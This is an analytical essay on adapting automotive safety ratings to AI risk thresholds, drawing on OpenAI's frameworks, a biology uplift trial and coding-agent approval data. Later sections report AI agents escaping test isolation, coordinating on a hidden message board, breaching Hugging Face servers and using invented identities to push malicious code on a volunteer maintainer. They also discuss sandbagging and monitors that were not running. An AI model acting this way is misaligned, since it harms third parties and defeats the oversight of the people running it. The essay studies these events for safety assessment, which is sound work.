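Rating deaths and dollars on one scale implies an exchange rate between them. The lowest figures that fit the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition are 1,000 deaths and $100 billion. If those are equally bad, one death is as bad as $100 million in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses 50 deaths and $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death. OpenAI doesn't present either figure as the price of a life, and both definitions are rough. But a company would need some such rate to compare a cyberattack with a poisoning, and it would do better to choose one openly.

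Harm to rights is harder to rate because it has no obvious unit. A recruitment tool that turns away thousands of qualified applicants because of their ethnicity injures no one physically, so under ISO 26262 it would be rated S0 and get no ASIL. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that regulators and companies might start with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths. It adds that discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption need their own metrics and shouldn't be neglected just because those metrics don't exist yet.

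Other fields have partial answers. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where vulnerable people gather, as in schools, hospitals and prisons, so a severity rating can depend on who is harmed as well as how many. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Criminal courts already rank those offences without converting them into deaths or dollars, and a scale for rights could rank breaches of discrimination or privacy law in a similar way. Damage to information is the hardest case. A campaign that swings an election may be very serious, but its effect on any one voter is small, and the 50-death line doesn't help rate it.

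### What makes exposure countable in a car

If a fault occurs λ times per hour of operation, the car spends a share *e* of its time in the dangerous situation (the exposure), and a share *u* of drivers fail to avoid the harm, then harm occurs about λ × *e* × *u* times per hour. With one fault in 100 million hours, a situation that takes up 10% of driving time, and half of drivers unable to avoid the harm, there is about one accident in two billion hours.

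This works because the fault and the driving situation are roughly independent. A connector in the brake controller is about as likely to fail on an open road as in a traffic jam, and nobody arranges for the failure and the traffic jam to coincide. Driving habits also change slowly, so the industry's shared catalogue of situations doesn't go out of date quickly.

### Accidents in ordinary use

The automotive approach carries over best to cases where a chatbot responds badly to someone using it in good faith. The company can see how often such conversations occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI did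 not give a number of users, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put it at roughly 800 million a week, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

The two percentages resemble the two ways of rating exposure in a car, by frequency and by duration. At 0.15% a week, the average user would have 0.078 such weeks a year, or about one every 13 years, which the ISO guidance would put in E1. The share of messages, well under 1% of use, suggests E1 or E2. Even with S3 and the worst controllability rating, the result is ASIL A or B, the level of a rear light or a camera.

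That rating seems far too low for a situation that 1.2 million people are in every week. It is low because an ASIL describes the exposure of one vehicle and doesn't rise when the manufacturer sells more of them. This is defensible for cars, since most faults affect one car at a time. A bad update to a chatbot reaches every user at once, so an AI scheme needs a second exposure figure for the number of people in the situation, alongside the chance that any one person is in it.

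OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when an event is this rare. If the true share of users were 0.10%, a detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would report 0.15%. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases would also report 0.15% if the true share were 0.30%. This threefold uncertainty matters little for rating exposure, because each exposure class is about ten times as wide as the one below and all three figures fall in the same class.

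The bigger gap is in the data on harm. The 0.15% counts people in a dangerous situation. Most of them would have had suicidal thoughts without ChatGPT, and many may get a helpful answer. To estimate harm, OpenAI would also have to publish how often the model answers badly in these conversations and how much difference a bad answer makes. It reported that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but not the rate before or after. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. If the remaining 9% applied to all 1.2 million people, 108,000 of them would get a bad answer each week. The real rate is almost certainly lower, because OpenAI chose the test cases for being hard. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,200 people would get a bad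 answer each week.

Even what counts as a bad answer is uncertain. When OpenAI had clinicians rate model responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, pairs of raters agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

A rater cannot safely multiply an AI model's average failure rate by the exposure, as an engineer does with a brake. The model's failures probably cluster in long, ambiguous, emotional conversations, where a good answer matters most, and an average over ordinary conversations would hide that pattern. Raters would get a better estimate by rating those conversations separately, as carmakers do with "motorway" and "car park".

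Usage data also cover only users, so they leave out people affected by someone else's use of a system, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software or a person who appears in a deepfake.

### Deliberate misuse

Exposure ratings assume that a failure and a dangerous situation coincide by chance, but an adversary makes them coincide on purpose. If one of ChatGPT's 800 million users wanted to build a weapon, the share of users in that situation would be about one in a billion. A carmaker would rate this E0, which means QM whatever the severity. But that user would be in the situation constantly and would keep trying until something worked.

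The rater needs to know here how many people have the intention, skill, money and access to the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that no single organisation holds this information. AI companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious groups and on weak points in society. Company records of blocked accounts would give a minimum, since they leave out people the company didn't detect.

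One response is to assume an attacker exists and rate exposure at its maximum. The rating then depends on severity and on how well the developer or others can stop the attack. This is cautious, but it rates every potentially lethal misuse with poor controllability ASIL D, whether the danger is common or remote.

A developer can also reduce exposure by choosing its users. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the arguments a company could make for a model's safety, meaning that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. This has no good parallel in cars, because carmakers don't choose who drives them. The argument is stronger for a few hundred vetted network defenders than for the public, and it fails if somebody steals the model.

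### Loss of control

There is no record of mass casualties caused by a model that escaped human control, so the rate can't be estimated by dividing events by hours of operation. The record shows only that this hasn't happened yet, and it comes from models that differ from those that might cause it.

Koessler and colleagues recommended gathering data on near misses and small-scale harm for this purpose, and some such incidents had been reported by the summer of 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real-world systems during evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, treats the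 Hugging Face incident as a sign of growing risk.

These incidents are good evidence that a model can leave its test environment and do unauthorised things outside it, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of test runs in which a model had a chance to break out. Testers also often lower a model's safeguards on purpose, so the rate in a test wouldn't be the rate in a product. Estimating the rate of fatal incidents would also require knowing how many break-ins of this kind occur for each one that kills people, which can only be guessed because there are no deaths to count.

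Unlike a brake, an AI model may perform differently in a safety test than in real conditions because it is being tested, which would make the measurement unreliable. OpenAI studies this behavior, known as "sandbagging". Where it can't work around the problem, it proposes assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could do.

### Capability in place of likelihood

Given these difficulties, AI developers mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues describe training computation as a rough proxy for capabilities, and capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Measures closer to risk better reflect what people care about, but they are harder to take.

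A capability threshold can go wrong because risk also depends on how often people attempt an attack and how much harm a successful one does. In two invented cases, a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. In the first, 1,000 gangs a year try to extort money by hacking, so the model adds ten successful attacks a year. In the second, one group every ten years tries to release a pathogen, so the model adds one successful release per thousand years. If each hack costs $10 million, the first model adds $100 million of losses a year with near certainty. If a release kills 100,000 people, the second adds an average of 100 deaths a year, but from a catastrophe that will probably never happen. Anyone setting thresholds has to decide which case deserves the stricter safeguard, and can't do so from the model's test scores alone.

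Koessler and colleagues would prefer, in principle, a risk threshold, which sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. For example, a threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing some amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already use such thresholds. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that US nuclear operators must show that the risk of reactor core damage is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 10⁻⁶. A hundred reactors exactly at the core damage limit would together average about one such accident per century.

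The arguments for such limits are good. A company that has set its limit in advance can't decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the same unit applies to every danger, a company can also see whether it has been strict about pathogens and lax about hacking, which the example with the two models suggests could happen without its noticing. And a regulator who sets a limit on risk doesn't have to decide today which safeguards models will need in five years.

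Risk thresholds require an estimate of risk, which for AI rests mostly on modelling and judgment. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to estimate low, and the uncertainty makes this easy to do without lying. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. To do this, a company chooses the acceptable risk, models the steps from a capability to the harm, and finds the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The estimate informs each decision but should not automatically determine it.

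The method removes some arbitrariness, but if the estimate is off by a factor of 100, the capability threshold may be badly placed. Its main benefit may be that the reasoning is written down, so outsiders can disagree with a particular step. Published frameworks don't yet go that far. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the document's tiers describe capabilities, and it gives no probabilities for any of them.

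Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, while AI companies largely govern themselves. Regulators also disagree about where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that treats a likelihood of 10⁻⁶ a year as acceptable, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations that treats 10⁻⁹ as unacceptable. An annual chance of one in 100 million would therefore meet the British limit and exceed the Swiss one. The activities differ, but some of that gap comes from different values, which better AI forecasting wouldn't reconcile.

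How strict a limit is depends on what it covers. The US aerospace industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which barely changed the total. If an AI developer split "cyberattack" into ten scenarios and gave each one the original limit, it would allow itself ten times the risk.

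### Risk compared with what?

When AI worsens a danger that already exists, Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually apply to marginal risk, the increase that the AI causes. Criminals attacked networks before chatbots existed, so a chatbot shouldn't be blamed for every cyberattack. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

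Marginal risk is hard to rate because it depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, a world with other companies' AI, or everything on the market including the developer's last model. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1%, and ten developers in turn release a model that raises it by a tenth of its current value. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk compared with the day before its release, but after the tenth release the chance is about 2.6%. If the baseline were the original 1%, the tenth developer would have to report an increase of 1.6 percentage points, even though earlier releases caused most of it.

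OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological capability avoids part of this, but the safeguards OpenAI requires can still depend on what other developers release. Under the marginal-risk clause of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

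The 2021 baseline fixes when a model counts as dangerous, but competitors' behaviour can still change what OpenAI does about it. The clause has a sensible rationale, since a strict refusal at OpenAI burdens legitimate users and prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere without obstacle. However, being "more protective than the other developer" requires little when the other developer has no protection at all. Koessler and colleagues had warned of a related danger, that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

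Ziosi and colleagues raised a broader objection from traditional safety work in 2026, warning that emerging practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management. They take much of their guidance from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide to safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under that definition, the person at risk faces the whole 2.6%, regardless of who contributed which part. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker can't subtract the danger of other cars either. It seems best to publish both the total risk, which shows whether society has a problem, and the marginal risk, which shows how much a particular developer could do about it.

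### A trial with novices in a laboratory

For one of the dangers behind these thresholds, researchers have measured how far model capability translates into real-world help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial tested whether access to language models, which had been outscoring experts on written biology tests, would help beginners do hands-on work.

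The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

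Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

Other results suggest a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards. They estimated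 that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

So few people finished that the trial could only have detected a large effect on the main outcome. A rough calculation suggests that a study of this size would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the completion rate with language models were about 20%, triple the rate without them. "No significant difference" therefore rules out a dramatic effect but not a moderate one. The pooled estimate is more informative, but it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded.

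Participants' activity records help explain the small effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner, but because of these errors they were no more likely to have asked for the right things. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, neither heavier use of the models nor more biology experience predicted who would benefit from them.

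The trial's lesson for capability thresholds is that test scores overstated what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025. The result does not measure today's risk, because developers have since released much stronger models, and a real attacker might have more time, more money, partners or better prompting skills. The trial also covers only laboratory work, not what an attacker would have to do before and after it.

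The trial also exposes a gap in the thresholds. Its control group, which used the internet without language models, comes close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, so the ratio of 1.42 is about as direct a measurement of the threshold as possible. But the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't state what ratio counts as the "meaningful" help that a High rating requires. Assessors could therefore use the estimate of 1.42 to argue for a High rating or the lower end of the interval to argue against it.

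### From uplift to a probability

The 1.42 is a multiplier, so a risk estimate also needs the number of people who attempt an attack, their chance of success without AI, and the number of deaths if they succeed. Experts have to estimate most of these by judgment.

Koessler and colleagues suggest ways to make the judgments less biased. A company could use a larger and more varied group of assessors, including some from outside the company. It could also divide a scenario into events, such as the five stages of making a biological weapon, and have different people estimate each one. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust their estimate to bring the final risk under the company's limit.

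Dividing the scenario reduces precision. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 32 when all five err the same way. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and a typical error is nearer a factor of five. But experts who read the same papers and share the same worries are likely to err together, which pushes the total error back towards 32.

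The likelihood of an attempt is the least certain estimate. Suppose experts agreed only that between one and 100 groups would attempt a biological attack in a given decade, and suppose the trial's interval held for current models. The number of successes would then range from 0.74 to 262 times the success rate without AI, about a 350-fold range. The laboratory trial contributes a factor of 3.5 and the number of groups a factor of 100. Ten more trials would narrow the trial's interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about the number of groups.

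A cyberattack estimate has the same structure, with attackers, attempts, success rates and losses, but attacks happen often enough that insurers and police can count them. A rater can compare last year's forecast with last year's losses and correct the method. An error in a pandemic estimate might go unnoticed for decades, until a pandemic occurred.

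## Judging whether people can prevent the harm

The third factor carmakers rate is the chance that somebody will prevent the harm. For a potentially fatal event in a situation that arises on nearly every drive, the level drops from D to B if the driver can easily avoid the harm, even though the electronics are the same.

People make the same argument for AI by pointing out that someone reviews the output or can switch the system off. Whether that deserves credit depends on who that person is and what they would actually do.

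### When the driver stops driving

SAE International, an engineering society, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Schildbach expects that safety assessments generally can't count on a driver to prevent harm from Level 3 upward, because the person in the car may be blind or may never have learned to drive. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, this also means that brakes and steering designed for a human driver receive higher integrity levels when an automated system relies on them, so engineers have to analyse them again.

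Controllability is harder to judge at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, found that some hazards can get different ASILs at different automation levels. It also treated a driver who has stopped paying attention as a possible foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2. An engineer could rate a hazard as more controllable because the car has a driver, even though that driver may be looking at a phone. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) lists the need to re-examine controllability among the problems that arise when people and machines share control.

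Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a substitute for driver controllability at Levels 4 and 5, where nobody is driving. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. They would measure how reliably the vehicle hands over to a fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, before the fault becomes dangerous. The evidence must include how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a safe stop, and how often it succeeded. They assign classes by the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few successful runs aren't enough. Engineers would need 299 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a fallback works at least 99% of the time, the ISO guidance figure for C1, and 29 to show the 90% that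 C2 requires.

The proposal also separates the fallback a system is designed to have from the one available in a given scene, since a truck can't use a blocked hard shoulder. Its measures are for machines and aren't part of ISO 26262, but all of them could be applied to a human reviewer too.

### "If a human can always override"

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) suggest that assistance systems normally need "no SIL if a human can always override the system". They still want a hazard and risk analysis, if only to show that no level is necessary. Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train maker Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, start from IEC 61508, so they discuss SILs rather than ASILs. To set the level, they treat the AI as a black box and ask what happens if it fails and what else could reduce the risk. A nursing robot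 that gives medicine or lifts patients would surely need a SIL, and so would autonomous driving.

A loose reading of the rule would exempt almost every chatbot and coding agent, because the user can ignore the advice or close the window. EU lawmakers, by contrast, did not let human oversight lower an AI system's category.

Saying that people "can" prevent a harm may mean that they have the power to or that they actually would. A driver whose lane assistant pulls towards the kerb feels it in the wheel at once and pulls back. A clerk who reads a fluent but wrong summary of a contract could reject it, but has no reason to. The automotive classes avoid this ambiguity by counting the people who would actually avoid the harm. The rule is sound if "can" is read that way, but somebody has to measure how often people override the system when they should.

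### Who is in the driver's seat?

An AI system has several candidates for the driver's role.

| Person | Sees the problem? | Has time? | Has the means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Often not, having asked because they didn't know | Usually for advice, less so for an agent that acts by itself | Can ignore an answer or stop an agent |
| An overseer, such as a recruiter who checks a ranking | Sees the result, but perhaps not the applicants far down the list | Depends on the workload | Only with the authority to overrule the system |
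| The developer's monitoring team | Only where monitoring is running | Depends on how fast alerts arrive and staff react | Can stop a model on its own servers, but not a stolen copy |
| The third party who is harmed | Often only once the harm has begun | Least of anyone | Can protect itself, but can't stop the model |

In deliberate misuse, the user can't be counted on to prevent the harm, because someone who wants a weapon won't override a model that is helping to make it. Even honest users may not notice mistakes such as the wrong cloning advice that the models gave novices in the laboratory trial. Catching such an error takes the expertise that the novice went to the model for.

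### What people do with an approve button

Coding agents are the best source of numbers, because they write and run software on a person's behalf and often ask permission first. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate proves little on its own, since most of the commands are harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

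To find out whether people would catch a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know what the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A carmaker would rate this C3, because C2 requires that at least 90% of drivers can avoid the harm.

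The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful or more trusting. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. In August 2026 it replaced the requests, for most individual and small-team customers, with "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks risky actions. The classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, which is far better than the testers did. It would still be rated C3, by one percentage point.

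People and the classifier seem to miss the same commands. The testers caught 13.6% of commands overall, but only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, about 5%. Adding a human behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A rater therefore shouldn't multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

Anthropic also compared real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for 6.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

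Some of the data reflect better on human judgment. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of them, so people do read what they are asked about when the question is larger and rarer. Users may also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% is not a detection rate. Anthropic's study of its agents, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. Watching for trouble may well be a better use of attention than approving every step, but the study did not measure how many mistakes the interruptions prevented.

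### OpenAI's monitoring and the Hugging Face incident

A developer's monitoring team ought to do better than a tired user, since watching is its job. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than its products have and in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

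People had several chances to step in. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for the June alert, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the agents. On-call staff decided that the evaluation needn't stop |
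| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. It then rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |

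OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on any of these days, and it had two weeks between the June alert and the intrusion. But nobody there both understood what was going on and had the authority to stop it. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. A rater who asks whether "the developer" would see a problem can therefore get a yes that means little, because the people who see the problem may not have the authority to stop it.

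OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* attributes the gap, citing chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, to the company underestimating the model. This is a reason for caution about giving credit for monitoring, since the monitors weren't running where the developer had misjudged the danger.

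OpenAI now thinks that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company was testing the monitors on an incident it already understood. Someone also has to be convinced by an alert, and in June no one was. If monitors caught 95% of such episodes and responders made the right call on 80% of the alerts, the team would stop 76% of the episodes, which is again C3. A new OpenAI rule addresses responders' decisions. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

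An AI agent can still do a lot in half an hour. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. If those were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend, another 30 minutes would have added about 180.

### When the third party has to step in

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring connected the warning signs, and staff then closed the entry points, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They could defend their own systems but couldn't stop the agents, which were running on somebody else's computers.

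To work out what the attacker had done, Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own servers instead. A filter that makes misuse harder can therefore also leave the victim with less control over the harm, which its designers probably didn't intend. A rater who looks only at the developer's side won't notice this effect.

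Hugging Face has security staff and runs AI models as part of its business. A dental practice attacked over the same weekend might not have found out until Monday, if at all. Carmakers also consider other people's reactions when they rate controllability, but they can assume that nearly any pedestrian knows how to step back from a car.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. It gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

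| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It hadn't told them to keep away from real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without leaving its scope. The rate of 10 in 122 therefore describes those conditions, not ordinary use. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

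The most serious case was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's staff noticed only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. They then stopped every run within about an hour, which shows they had the time and means to act once they knew. But nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, so for up to three days the only person in a position to stop the code was the outside volunteer reviewing it.

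AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and the most serious attempts all failed, but this doesn't show that outsiders can reliably prevent harm. Even if the 19 actions had been independent attempts and people had stopped every one, that would show with 95% confidence only that they stop at least 85%, which falls short of C2. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent attempts. AISI also judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

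### Where the credit is justified

Both incidents happened in tests of attack skills, and most AI agents do more routine work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the Anthropic study behind the interruption figures found most agent actions to be low-risk and reversible, with only a tiny fraction irreversible. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. People therefore need to intervene less often, but this doesn't make their interventions more likely to succeed.

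A company that limits what an agent may do can also create options that a driver doesn't have. It can undo the agent's changes (for example, by restoring a backup), cap how fast the agent works, withdraw its access, or require a person's approval for the few actions that matter.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to issue refunds of up to €50 each, and a member of staff checks the log every eight hours. With a cap of 20 refunds an hour, the shop can lose at most €8,000 between checks, some of which it may get back. Without the cap, an agent that issued 1,000 an hour could lose €400,000 in the same time. The cap makes a check every eight hours frequent enough to limit the loss. It reduces severity as much as it improves controllability, so a rater can count it towards either. Schildbach notes that a carmaker's safety goal may aim at both, but a rater who lowers both ratings for the same cap has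 counted it twice.

A more basic objection to this kind of credit is that a developer's own monitoring team is more like a backup brake circuit, which carmakers leave out of the rating, than like a driver, who isn't part of the brake system. When a bank connects an agent to a payment system that already lets clerks recall transfers, the clerks are more like the driver. If a monitoring team earned its developer a lower tier, the developer might then be allowed to monitor less. It seems better to credit the team later, when somebody assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. The alternative is to give the credit earlier and require the developer to monitor at the standard it claimed.

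Anyone who claims the credit should have to show that people catch planted errors under a normal workload and late in the day, since Anthropic's testers got worse as they went on. By the arithmetic of the fallback tests, catching 29 out of 29 planted errors would support C2, and C1 would take 299 out of 299. Detection and response together must also finish before the harm occurs, even on the worst day of the week, because Hugging Face's intrusion spread over a weekend. Finally, it must be possible to undo everything the agent can do. Restoring a database would not be enough if the agent could also leak medical records.

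A coding agent that works on a copy of the code in an isolated environment could meet these conditions. Somebody still has to test the isolation, because OpenAI's agents were also in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic's engineers warn that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep. The same agent deserves much less credit if it has the passwords to a live production system. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but given how its testers performed, that advice helps only if the reviews are few and the reviewer hasn't already handled dozens of requests that day.

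Human intervention deserves almost no credit once a model has given someone weapons instructions. The reader intends harm and can't be made to forget the instructions, so the developer would be too late if it closed the account an hour later. The rating is C3 unless someone can show that a later step, such as buying the materials, would stop most attempts.

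## Combining the ratings into a tier

Once engineers have settled the three ratings, they read the ASIL off a table, which takes no further judgment. The two illustrations below apply the same table to a hospital alert for a single condition and a general-purpose coding agent with network access. ISO 26262 covers neither system, so the levels only show how the method works. The alert is the easier case, and it fits Braband and Schäbe's view that the ordinary methods can set an integrity level for an AI system with a safety task, as for any other controller.

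### First illustration: a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. The hospital software company Epic Systems sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. In the illustration, a fault stops the alerts without anyone noticing, and a patient then develops sepsis.

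Severity is S3, because 755 of the 7,401 patients with sepsis (10%) died in hospital. For exposure, a patient's visit is the closest equivalent to a drive. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of visits overall and in 2.2% to 7.1% at the individual health systems, all within the E3 band of 1% to 10%.

Controllability is C2, though the evidence for this rating is thinner. Doctors and nurses can recognise sepsis without the software, but late recognition will harm some patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a different alert at five hospitals, with 6,877 sepsis patients. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). If the delay caused the whole difference, about 97 in 100 patients would avoid dying from it, and both ends of the interval fall within the C2 band of 90% to 99%. But patients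 were not randomly assigned to a quick response, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A patient who gets no alert may also wait much longer than three hours.

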